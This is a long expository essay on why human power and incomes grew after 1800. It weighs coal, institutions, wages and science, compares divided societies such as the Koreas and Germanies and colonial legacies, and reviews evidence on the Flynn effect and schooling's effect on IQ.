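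Most of the growth in human power followed from the markets and scientific societies of early modern Europe, so religion would deserve considerably more credit if the marriage bans helped to create them. The idea is plausible, but so far there is some support for its psychological part and little direct evidence for the rest.

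## Why did most of the growth come after 1800?

Human power grew so much after 1800 mainly because people learned to get work out of coal and had begun to improve their technology by studying nature systematically. Institutions helped with both. The institutions that produced and spread knowledge probably explain more of the growth than the rules economists have studied most, which protect property and limit rulers.

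By 1800 states, writing and markets were thousands of years old, and moralizing religions had dominated most of Eurasia for centuries. Societies with all four had flourished before, but their growth had always slowed or reversed. Morris estimates that energy use per person in the leading societies fell between 100 and 600 CE and did not regain its Roman level until about 1100, in Song dynasty China. Adam Smith thought that growth in any country would end once its people had made full use of its soil, climate and position, and the economist David Ricardo still agreed in 1817.

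Growth sped up first in Britain and then elsewhere. Historians have proposed four main reasons, and the evidence can't fully separate them. Voth points out in *Culture and the Great Escape* that only one country went first, so statistics can do little to decide between the explanations.

### Rulers who keep their promises

The best-known institutional answer comes from Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that people invest only if they expect their ruler to leave them the proceeds. English kings had given people little reason to expect this. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the loan and then paid nothing for several years. The lenders got their money back only in 1628, after his death.

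In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with rulers who accepted limits on their power. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and many members were wealthy men with property to protect. Parliament also set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, and judges became more independent.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Yet the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. A lender who would accept 4 percent from a safe borrower needs about 14 percent from one who has a 9 percent chance of repaying nothing (0.91 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04). So a fall this large suggests lenders had come to trust the government.

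The loans paid for a war against France, so the new arrangements clearly added to England's military power. Their effect on industry is much less certain. North and Weingast acknowledge that they had too little data to test the effect on the economy as a whole. The Dutch did not industrialise first, even though they were already borrowing at 4 percent when the English Crown was paying between 6 and 30 percent.

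The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, accepts in *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment* (2024) that Britain's political institutions were necessary, but thinks they were not sufficient. Secure property and open markets help people make better use of what they already know how to do, but those gains are limited. If merchants lose 20 percent of their goods to tolls, theft and fraud, perfect courts and honest officials could raise the amount that arrives by a quarter at most, from 80 percent to 100 percent. Mokyr says that North and others simply assumed that inventions would follow once the incentives were right.

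### Coal

Before people used much coal, they lived in what the historian Tony Wrigley called "the organic economy", a term that Campop (2024), a blog by Cambridge population historians, explains. Nearly all their energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood. Plants capture less than 0.5 percent of the energy in sunlight, and land that grows wood or feeds sheep can't also grow wheat. In a column for VoxEU, Wrigley gives figures for England and Wales, shown here in millions of gigajoules (GJ) a year:

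| Decade | People and draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 36 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 60 | 22 | 2 | 84 | 50% |
| 1800–09 | 76 | 19 | 14 | 409 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 118 | 2 | 26 | 1,689 | 92% |

Total energy use rose 28-fold while the population rose about 5.5-fold. If a hectare of woodland yields as much heat each year as 2.5 tonnes of coal, replacing the coal used each year in the 1850s with firewood would have taken about 23 million hectares of woodland, more than the 15 million hectares of land in England and Wales.

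At first people used coal only for heat. The steam engine let them use it for work, and the difference this made is easiest to see by comparing coal with a labourer. A labourer who works at 75 watts for 8 hours a day, 300 days a year, does about 0.65 GJ of work. A tonne of good coal contains about 29 GJ, or 45 times as much. Most of that heat went to waste, however. In another VoxEU column, the economic historian Robert Allen reports how much coal engines burned for each horsepower-hour, and from this one can calculate how much work they got out of a tonne:

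- **Early 18th century:** 45 pounds per horsepower-hour, so a tonne gave 0.13 GJ, or about 60 days of a labourer's work.
- **Mid-19th century:** 2 pounds per horsepower-hour, so a tonne gave 3 GJ, or about four and a half years of a labourer's work.

A miner who dug 200 tonnes a year could therefore supply later engines with enough coal to do the work of about 900 labourers.

Better organisation could not have produced this growth with muscle power alone. A state can coordinate 10,000 labourers, and a workshop can divide tasks among its workers, but every worker needs food. On 3,000 kilocalories a day, a labourer eats about 4.6 GJ of food a year to do 0.65 GJ of work, so doubling the work requires roughly twice as much food and farmland. A coal-burning engine runs on the remains of plants that grew hundreds of millions of years ago, so its fuel doesn't compete with food for farmland. It can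 also deliver the power of a thousand men to a single shaft, day and night.

Coal is less convincing as an explanation of why growth began. It had always been in the ground, and people in China were burning it many centuries before 1800. Even in England, according to Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in the early 17th century, before steam engines, when people burned it to heat houses and boil salt. Soft Machines cites the energy researcher Vaclav Smil's estimate that fossil fuels did not overtake firewood worldwide until the late 19th century. Wrigley's claim is more modest than that coal started everything. In his 2010 book, he mainly asks why the industrial revolution didn't soon end, and coal explains that well.

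The historian Kenneth Pomeranz added colonies to the explanation in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that the Yangzi delta in China was about as prosperous as England until the late 18th century. England then grew beyond what its own land could support because it had coal close to its industries and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people grew most of the cotton and sugar. He estimated that replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture. But Spain had a vast American empire for three centuries and did not industrialise early. Allen's wage figures also suggest that by the 18th century most Asian workers could afford little more than they needed to survive, while workers in London lived far better.

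### Machines that paid

Allen uses those wages to explain why Britons built the machines. London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, largely through trade. Employers there had to compete for workers, and firewood became twice as expensive as coal for the same heat, which made it worthwhile to mine coal and ship it down the coast. By the 18th century Britain had high wages and very cheap energy.

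Suppose a machine costs £20 a year to own and run, and does the work of one person. An employer who pays that person £25 a year gains by buying it, while one who pays £10 loses. Allen calculates in *The Industrial Revolution in miniature* that the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. French manufacturers knew about the jenny, because their government had obtained one by 1771 and promoted it, but by the late 1780s France had only 900, compared with more than 20,000 in England. As steam engines became more efficient, they also became profitable where coal was expensive or labour was cheap.

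Other historians doubt that wages were high in spinning, the industry that matters most here. In *Spinning the industrial revolution*, Humphries and Schneider found that the women and children who spun by hand earned little, and that their earnings did not rise much before the new machines appeared. Allen replied that much of the evidence on output came from schools and charities, which took in unusually unproductive spinners.

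The geography of English industry is also hard to reconcile with Allen's explanation. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and nearness to coal predicted little. In the 2020 version, they measured skill by the share of older men who worked as mechanics or toolmakers. Skill, low wages and access to markets together explained 70 percent of the variation in textile employment.

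That comparison doesn't refute Allen by itself, because wages in Lancashire could have been low for England and still high for Europe. Kelly and colleagues answer that English labourers also got more done, so the same amount of work cost no more in England than in France. Skilled workers were cheaper in England. On balance, high wages seem to explain why France was slow to adopt the jenny better than they explain where the English built their mills.

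### Knowledge that feeds on itself

Mokyr's own explanation is that Europeans changed how they acquired knowledge. He distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, which Nobel Prize (2025) summarises for general readers. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature and shows why something works. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, such as recipes and drawings, for making it work. A brewer who knows no chemistry can follow a recipe but can improve it only by trial and error, while one who knows why the recipe works has a better idea of what to try next.

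Scientific knowledge and practical invention can also advance each other. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2025) gives the steam engine as an example. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had designed a model steam engine. The first practical engines condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, so that air pressure pushed a piston down. A century later, Sadi Carnot's attempt to understand engines helped found the science of heat. Kremer's model gives each person a fixed chance of inventing something. Feedback between science and invention raises that chance without making people any cleverer.

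Mokyr thinks the loop became strong in Europe because scholars in different countries wrote to one another, published what they found and competed for reputation. Europe was also divided into many states, so a thinker persecuted by one ruler could often move to another state. Many of these scholars believed, like Francis Bacon, that studying nature should make life better, and tried to get their findings to people who could use them.

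Critics say this gives science too much credit for the early factories. The historian of technology Donald Cardwell wrote that nothing in the new textile machines would have puzzled Archimedes. Voth notes that many of the public lectures historians cite were entertainment, often about electricity, which then had few practical uses. He warns that widening "science" to include every practical improvement makes the claim nearly true by definition. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, adds that the Enlightenment itself still needs explaining, and that it can't easily explain why Britain industrialised first because it reached from Scotland to Russia.

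These objections are strong for the cotton mills of the 1780s but weak for later developments. Nobody could have discovered nuclear fission by tinkering, and the artificial fertiliser that helps feed billions of people came from laboratory chemistry. Most of the growth in energy use since 1800, and an even larger share of the growth in military force, came in the 20th century, when science mattered far more than it had in the 1780s.

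### How the causes fit together

James Watt's steam engine needed all four. In the 1760s Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, measured how much steam a model engine wasted and found a way to waste less. Building a full-sized engine was harder, and he wrote that the main obstacle "is always smith-work". John Wilkinson solved part of the problem with a machine for boring cannon, which could also make an accurate cylinder. Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, which gave his partner Matthew Boulton a reason to invest. Many of their early customers owned mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, and paid them a share of the money saved on fuel.

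The four explanations also answer somewhat different questions. Allen's prices help explain why it paid to use machines in Britain before it did in France. Mokyr's account better explains why Europeans could keep inventing machines, and coal better explains why a shortage of land didn't stop growth. Nuvolari suggests that Mokyr's and Allen's explanations will turn out to be complementary, since Mokyr's describes people's capabilities and Allen's describes their incentives.

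Each cause also depended on the others. Kelly and colleagues argue that cheap coal mattered early on as a source of heat for metalworkers, whose skills then made complicated machines possible. The high wages came partly from naval power and conquest, and Allen's *Why Britain industrialised when others did not* calls the Industrial Revolution a "knock-on effect" of British imperialism. The navy relied on a government that could borrow cheaply, as North and Weingast would stress. Because of these links, we can't say what percentage of the growth each cause produced.

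### What is left for institutions?

If coal accounts for most of the growth in power, the claim that institutions drive dominance needs a large qualification. No government could have replaced 1,689 million GJ of coal a year with muscle power, however well organised. Once engines existed, very different governments could use them. Meiji Japan and the Soviet Union both became industrial powers without anything like England's settlement of 1688. Both needed ministries, engineers and schools, so organisation still mattered, but no single set of political rules was essential.

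If knowledge caused most of the growth, how much of it institutions explain depends largely on whether science counts as an institution. Organised science does, in the sense used here. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, had members, meetings and records, and its journal let strangers check and extend one another's results. But scientific discoveries are not institutions. Air pressure works the same way under any constitution, and a rival state can copy an engine without copying the institutions of the country that invented it.

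A defender of institutions can therefore credit them with much of the growth after 1800, but mostly the institutions that helped people find things out. Voth would also include churches, schools and armies that made people easier to employ in factories by training them to obey orders and keep time. Scientific institutions fit poorly with the stronger claim that institutions matter *instead of* intelligence, because their success depends on the intelligence of the people in them. They add to human power by getting able people to work on hard problems and build on one another's reasoning.

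## What happens when similar peoples live under different institutions?

Similar peoples can end up with very different incomes under different institutions. The widest gap is in Korea, which had been a single state for centuries before it was divided. People in the South now have about 28 times the income of people in the North. The eighty years since the division are too short for inborn abilities to have diverged, so the gap must have other causes. Most other gaps are much smaller, and war, migration or earlier differences partly explain nearly all of them.

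### What has to be the same

Researchers cannot assign institutions to countries at random, but they can study natural experiments, in which events produce a similar division, for example when a treaty splits a valley between two kings. If people on both sides had the same soil, crops, skills and customs before the split, a later gap in income probably comes from how the kings ruled.

The comparison is misleading if one side was already richer, if a war or flood hit only one side, or if people moved across the border. The effects of such differences multiply together. Suppose two kings each rule half of a valley, and one half ends up twice as rich as the other. If it was 1.25 times as rich at the start, and a war in the other half widened the gap by a factor of 1.2, the difference between the kings accounts for a factor of only 2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.2), or about 1.33, which is a third more income.

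### Korea

South Korea's central bank estimates that income per head in 2025 was 1.873 million won (about $1,300) in the North and 52.57 million won (about $37,000) in the South, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*. The North's figure is uncertain because its government publishes no official statistics, so the bank relies on intelligence and trade data, as Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025* explains. Prices also vary widely between regions. But even if northern incomes were three times the estimate, southern incomes would still be more than nine times as high.

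When the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea in 1945, the North was no poorer than the South and had most of the heavy industry and power stations that Japan had built as the colonial ruler. It industrialised quickly after the Korean War of 1950–53, but according to the OECD working paper *North Korea*, this did not last beyond the mid-1960s. If the two halves had equal incomes in 1965, the South's must have grown about 5.7 percent a year faster than the North's for 60 years to produce a 28-fold gap.

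War, foreign aid and sanctions all affected the two economies, but none explains most of this gap. American bombing destroyed most northern cities, yet the North's fastest growth came soon afterwards. Both sides received large amounts of aid. The North's economy shrank when Soviet support ended around 1990, but by then the South was already several times richer. The United Nations tightened sanctions on the North in 2017, and the North's output has since passed its 2017 level, according to Thairath's *North Koreas Economy Expands Over 3% for Third Consecutive Year* (2026). The South also gained from selling to rich countries, but the North's isolation was partly its government's choice.

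It is harder to say which institutions made the difference. South Korea had private firms, markets and a government that pushed companies to export. But it was a dictatorship for most of the period until 1987, so democracy can't explain why its growth began.

Income is also not the same as power. The North's total income is 1.8 percent of the South's, according to The Korea Times (2026), but the North has nuclear weapons and more than a million soldiers.

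### Germany

Germany's division is a weaker test of the effect of institutions than it looks. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations differed before communism and that the East had a worse start. It also confirms that incomes in the two parts were similar before the Second World War, and that by the end of the 1980s output per head in the communist East was less than half the western level.

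The border between East and West Germany followed the boundaries of old states and provinces. In 1925 blue-collar workers made up about 36 percent of the workforce in the future West and 47 percent in the future East. In December 1924 left-wing parties won 25 percent of the vote in the West and 41 percent in the East. After the war, reparations cost the East 1,065 Reichsmarks per person and the West 23. The Soviet Union also dismantled many eastern factories. By 1948 the East's stock of industrial buildings and machines was 69 percent of its 1936 level, while the West's had grown.

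As a result, East Germany's productivity per head was already a third below the West's when the state was founded in 1949, according to IWH's *The Nasty Gap*. If it began at 67 percent of the western level and ended at, say, 45 percent, it lost a third of its relative income under communism. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the final gap of 55 percent.

Migration may have widened the gap too. About a fifth of East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Of those who left, 61 percent had more than basic schooling, compared with 39 percent of West Germans. One can count this loss as an effect of communism, since many people were escaping it, but the migrants also made the West richer, so the gap exaggerates how badly the eastern economy worked.

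Since 1990 both parts of Germany have had the same laws and currency. Röhl's *35 Jahre Wiedervereinigung* (2025) reports that output per head in the five eastern states, excluding Berlin, rose from 33 percent of the western level in 1991 to 59 percent in 1995 and 72 percent in 2024. Economics Observatory's *Germany's reunification* gives a lower figure, 66 percent for 2023. A broader index that also covers employment, capital and research staff reached about 79 percent in 2025 and has hardly moved in five years, according to Tageblatt's *Ostdeutschland holt wirtschaftlich seit fünf Jahren nicht mehr auf* (2026).

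The rapid gains of the early 1990s suggest that institutions had held the East back, although huge payments from the West also helped. Better rules did not fully close the gap in 35 years, so bad institutions can leave damage that good ones repair only slowly. To explain the remaining gap, Röhl points to an ageing population, few big cities and few large companies that do their own research.

### Deaths among colonists

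Two countries can't show how much institutions matter in general, so Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared 64 former colonies in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). Simply comparing institutions with incomes would mislead, because rich countries can afford better courts and officials, so good institutions may be a result of wealth. The three researchers needed something that had changed institutions and affected incomes today only through that change.

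"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001) uses the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies to estimate how institutions affect income today. Most of these deaths were from malaria and yellow fever. Where Europeans could survive, as in Australia and New Zealand, many settled and demanded the property rights and elected assemblies they knew from home. Where they died quickly, as in the Congo, a few officials set up governments to extract wealth. Later rulers often kept the system they inherited.

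The method works only if the diseases did not also make the local population poor. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that local adults had largely acquired immunity. In Bengal and Madras, British troops died at a rate of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, compared with 11 to 13 per thousand for local troops, which was slightly lower than the rate for British troops in Britain.

For institutions, they used a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investors were from having the government seize their property. The calculation then has three steps:

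1. Where the settlers' death rate was 2.7 times as high, the safety score today is 0.61 points lower on average.
2. In the same places, the natural logarithm of income per head is about 0.57 lower, which means that income is about 44 percent lower.
3. If deaths long ago affect income today only through institutions, each point of the score is worth 0.57 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.94. One more point therefore multiplies income by about 2.6.

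Chile scored 2.24 points higher than Nigeria for its institutions. By this estimate, institutions as good as Chile's would eventually make Nigeria about eight times as rich. Chile was actually more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the eightfold increase as an upper limit, because part of the difference in scores may be error. In a 2000 working paper, they attributed about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

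In 2002 Acemoglu and colleagues described a "reversal of fortune" among the places that Europeans colonised: those that were richest in 1500 tend to be among the poorest today. Mexico, Peru and India had large cities then, while the future United States and Australia had few or none. There are no income figures for 1500, so they used the share of people living in towns as a measure of wealth. Places where that share was ten percentage points lower in 1500 are now about twice as rich on average. Climate and soil can't easily explain this, because they changed little while the ranking reversed. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Europeans had more to gain from extraction where there were already many people to tax and put to work.

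### Doubts about the data

The economist David Albouy checked the death rates one by one in a critique with the same main title as the original paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He found that the original had given 36 of its 64 countries rates from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The figures also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who die faster, and with labourers and bishops. When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between death rates and institutions was no longer reliable.

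Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, accepted that a few extremely high rates could distort the results. They capped these rates and found that the link, if anything, became stronger. They rejected Albouy's proposal to discard much of the sample, including all of Latin America, and said he had classified campaigns inconsistently.

The reply answers the objection that a few extreme numbers produced the result, but the estimate of 0.94 still depends heavily on which countries are included. It falls to 0.58 without African countries. The difference between Chile's score and Nigeria's would then multiply income by about 3.7 instead of eight. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that the link between settler deaths and this score is much weaker within Africa alone. The research makes it likely that colonial rule had lasting effects, but it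 can't establish their size.

### Institutions or schooling?

Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer raised a different objection in 2004. Settlers brought skills and schooling as well as laws, so low death rates may have made countries rich by making them better educated. When Glaeser and colleagues analyzed schooling and political institutions together, schooling predicted income but institutions did not.

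They also criticised the safety score because it can measure a ruler's policy rather than a lasting rule. A dictator who chooses to leave businesses alone can earn a high score even if no law stops him from changing his mind, as in Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew. In their view, poor countries often escape poverty under dictators with good policies and improve their political institutions later. South Korea fits this sequence well.

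In 2014 Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego replied using a separate source of variation in schooling, the number of Protestant missionaries in each colony in the early 20th century. Missionaries founded schools, often in places few Europeans settled. With this measure, each extra year of schooling raised income by roughly 6 to 10 percent, about what economists find when they compare individual workers. Institutions still had a large effect. But missionaries may have chosen promising places and changed more than schooling, so the reply is open to the same kind of doubt as the original study.

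East Germans were about as well educated as West Germans, and somewhat better educated in technical subjects, according to IWH, yet they produced less than half as much. Schooling alone therefore can't make a country rich, though it may still be necessary. Since governments run most schools, much of the effect of schooling also depends on institutions.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for this research. Acemoglu told reporters that the work broadly supported democracy, but that democracy was no cure-all and was hard to introduce. He accepted that authoritarian countries can grow quickly but argued that their growth is less stable and produces less original innovation. He also said that the three had compared the results of different colonial strategies without examining whether colonialism was good or bad.

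### Old borders inside one country

Comparisons within a country avoid many of these problems, because people on both sides of an old border now have the same national laws, currency and army. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the *mita*, Spanish officials made communities in part of the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In 2010 the economist Melissa Dell compared Peruvian households just inside and just outside the old *mita* boundary, along a stretch where the terrain and the people were similar. Two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 percent less, and more of their children were stunted.

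In Dell's explanation, the area outside the mita did better even though its institutions were also unfair. Spain kept large landowners out of the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners took over much of the land and exploited their workers, but they had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Places with few roads remained poor, and people there still farm mostly to feed themselves.

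In 2018 Dell, Nathan Lane and Pablo Querubin studied villages on either side of an old border in what is now southern Vietnam. On one side, the Vietnamese state of Dai Viet had governed through villages, which collected taxes and organised soldiers and public works. On the other, under the Khmer (Cambodian) kingdom, people depended on personal ties to powerful patrons. Households on the Dai Viet side now consume about a third more. Their villages have also been better at organising schools and other shared services, long after the old state disappeared. Dell and colleagues conclude that people who had to govern their villages together developed habits of cooperation and passed them on.

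A strong state doesn't always have this effect. In the early 17th century, several groups in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo came together in the Kuba Kingdom, which had taxes, police, courts with juries and a council that could check the king. The neighbouring Lele, who traced their origins to the same ancestors, did not join. Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel (2017) asked descendants of both groups to play a game much like the coin game used in research on religion, in which players could keep extra money without anyone knowing. The descendants of the Kuba cheated more than those of the Lele.

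Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to obey rules when police and courts will enforce them anyway. The result may differ from Vietnam's because Dai Viet left much of the work to villagers, while Kuba officials did it themselves. This is a guess, since there is only one case of each kind. The Kuba study also measured honesty in a game rather than wealth or power. Still, it suggests that good formal institutions don't always improve the habits they depend on.

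### Advantages that travel with people

Louis Putterman and David Weil found in 2010 that the history of a country's people predicts its income much better than the history of its territory. This is evidence against the idea that institutions belong to places. Putterman and Weil estimated where the ancestors of each country's present population had lived in 1500, then averaged the histories of those places. For example, if 80 percent of a country's ancestors came from regions with 6,000 years of farming and 20 percent from regions with 2,000, the country scores 5,200 years, regardless of how long its own land has been farmed. Countries whose people have ancestors with longer experience of farming and states tend to be richer today.

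Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong reported a similar pattern in technology in the same year. They recorded which techniques people in each region used in 1000 BCE, at the time of Christ and in 1500 CE. Technology in 1500 strongly predicted income today, especially after they allowed for migration. In 2014 Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Putterman showed that the reversal of fortune also depends on whether one follows territories or peoples. It appears among territories, but the descendants of peoples who were ahead in 1500 are generally still ahead.

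These results do not show that the advantages are genetic. Migrants bring languages, crops, tools, literacy, business contacts and ideas about law, all of which they can pass on to their children. European settlers also took the best land by force and often kept other groups out of schools and government. The ancestry figures can't separate these causes from one another or from genes.

Cases where ancestry stayed the same are more informative. Most people in Hong Kong come from families in neighbouring southern China, but in the late 1970s they were more than ten times as rich as people on the mainland. After China's government allowed markets and foreign trade, the mainland's income per head rose more than 20-fold in about 45 years. No genetic change could have caused either the gap or the growth. The technological ranking of regions has also changed over longer periods. In 1000 BCE, Egypt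 and the Near East were well ahead of northern Europe.

### The Maori and the Moriori

Two Polynesian peoples diverged so far that one conquered the other within days. Polynesians reached New Zealand around 1300 CE. Some of their descendants, the Moriori, later settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, and lost contact with the Maori who remained. The biologist and geographer Jared Diamond used the two peoples as a natural experiment in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997).

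The Chathams were too cold for the Polynesians' tropical crops, so the Moriori lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. They numbered about 2,000, with few specialists and no distant neighbours to learn from, much as in Tasmania. Their strict law against killing helped them live together on small islands. In northern New Zealand, Maori grew sweet potatoes, lived more densely, built forts and often fought wars.

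In late 1835 about 900 Maori from two tribes sailed to the Chathams on a European ship, with muskets, clubs and axes. The Moriori, who greatly outnumbered the first arrivals, held a council, decided to keep their law and offered to share the islands. The Maori killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 were still alive.

The two peoples had been apart for only a few centuries, so inborn abilities are again a very unlikely cause. Institutions played a part, since one people had trained for war and the other had outlawed it. But climate accounted for much of the difference in their institutions, and the ship and muskets came from Europeans. The invaders had themselves lost land to other Maori who acquired muskets first. The case shows how quickly power can diverge among people of common descent, and it fits Diamond's emphasis on geography at least as well as it fits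 an institutional explanation.

### How large are the gaps?

| Comparison | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| South and North Korea, 2025 | Income per head | 28 |
| Chile and Nigeria, part due to institutions | Income per head | Up to about 8 |
| West and East Germany, 1991 | Output per head | 3 |
| Outside and inside Peru's mita area | Household consumption | 1.3 |
| Dai Viet and Khmer sides in Vietnam | Household consumption | 1.3 |

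Of the neighbours compared here, only the two Koreas differ in income per person by a factor in the tens, while humanity's total energy use has grown about 24,000-fold since the early Holocene. Most of that growth came from population, so it is not directly comparable with gaps in income per person. South Korea's whole economy is about 56 times the size of the North's. Per person, South Koreans use very roughly ten times as much energy as North Koreans, close to the 12-fold rise in the world average over the entire Holocene. Institutions can therefore make an enormous difference to how well people live, but the gaps between neighbouring societies are far smaller than the growth in humanity's total power.

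In pairs such as North and South Korea or East and West Germany, the poorer society can use what the rest of the world has learned. North Korea has electricity, artificial fertiliser and rockets, and its army could easily defeat ancient Rome's. East German engineers studied the same physics as West German ones. These comparisons therefore measure how well institutions put existing knowledge to use. We can learn much less from them about how institutions help create knowledge. If every country had been governed like North Korea since 1800, there might have been far fewer inventions to borrow, and no natural experiment can show how many fewer.

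## Do schools and modern life make people better at thinking?

Schooling makes people better at many intelligence-test tasks, and scores on those tests rose greatly during the 20th century. People seem to have improved more at particular kinds of thinking, such as finding abstract patterns, than at thinking in general. So even if the brain people inherit has hardly changed since the ice age, what they can do with it has changed. A newborn from present-day Lyon raised in a forager band in 10,000 BCE would learn to track deer rather than read, and the child's mind would work very differently from the minds of relatives at home.

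### The rise in test scores

Test designers give a new intelligence test to a large sample and set the average score at 100, with a standard deviation of 15. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that Americans scored higher on old versions of a test than on new ones. The samples for the newer versions must have done better, so the same performance earned a lower score. Flynn found a gain of 14 points between 1932 and 1978, according to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

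Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. The gains differed by type of test:

| Type of test | Typical task | Points gained per year | Total at that rate, 1909–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Complete a pattern of shapes | 0.41 | 43 |
| Spatial | Rotate a figure in the mind | 0.30 | 31 |
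| Full-scale | A mixture | 0.28 | 29 |
| Crystallized | Define a word | 0.21 | 22 |

The tests must leave out much of what makes people competent. Taken literally, the full-scale figure means that an average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet people of that time ran railways, farms and governments.

The rise was far too fast to be genetic. Researchers have proposed many causes, including better food, less disease, smaller families and longer schooling. The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance* notes that gains in Europe were smaller during the Second World War. Several of these explanations fit that pattern equally well.

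### Brothers in Norway

Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. Norway has some of the best data because its army tested nearly every young man. The average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

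Some writers blamed the fall in scores on less able parents having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. If the explanation were right, more children would come from low-scoring families, but younger brothers would not score lower than their older brothers, because full brothers have the same parents and on average neither inherits better genes.

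Scores changed between brothers, rising by about 0.20 points per year of birth before 1975 and falling by about 0.33 afterwards, almost exactly as they did between families. The close match depends on statistical adjustments for changes in how birth order affects scores, for missing scores, and for the tendency of very high scorers to have brothers closer to the average. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) also reports a simpler calculation without these adjustments, which found a rise and a fall within families, but the fall was much smaller. Genes are still a very unlikely cause of either trend, but the comparison can't show which part of the environment changed.

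In the United States, IQ scores are still rising, but apparently more slowly. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the results of 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 editions of a leading adult IQ test. The gain was 1.2 points per decade, down from about 3 in earlier decades. A separate group of 98 sixteen-year-olds showed the same gain. Both samples are small, and the pandemic came between the two editions.

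### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but this doesn't prove that schooling raises scores, because children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer. To find out what schooling adds, researchers need cases where pupils got extra schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with municipalities making the change in different years between 1955 and 1972. Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, examined the army's test results for 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

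Suppose one town made the change for boys born in 1954 and another for boys born in 1957. Brinch and Galloway would compare how much scores rose between the boys of 1953 and 1954 in each town. A lasting difference between the towns can't distort the result, because the researchers measure each town against its own past. The Flynn effect can't distort it either, if it raised scores equally in both. Clever boys could choose to stay at school, but this doesn't distort the result because their choices didn't determine when their town changed its rules.

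The reform raised the average score by 0.60 points. That sounds tiny, but most boys already stayed beyond the old minimum, so it added only 0.163 years of schooling on average:

0.603 points ÷ 0.163 years ≈ 3.7 points per extra year

With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 2 to 5.5 points. A simple comparison of men with more and less schooling gives 5.1 points per year, presumably because abler boys tend to stay in school longer. Brinch and Galloway also tested the reform as if it had happened two years earlier or later than it did, and found no significant effect. They found no sign that families had moved to get their children into the new schools. But the reform also standardised the curriculum, so some of the gain may have come from better lessons.

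These men's scores rose by about 1.6 points in total, so the reform accounts for more than a third of the Flynn effect in that group. Researchers can rarely trace so much of the effect to one cause.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. The studies had used three kinds of comparison:

| Who the researchers compared | Gain per extra year | Main weakness |
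|---|---|---|
| People with similar early scores who later had more or less education | 1.2 points | Early tests capture only part of the difference between them |
| Pupils before and after a change in the law | 2.1 points | Covers mainly pupils who would have left early |
| Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 points | Nobody has checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

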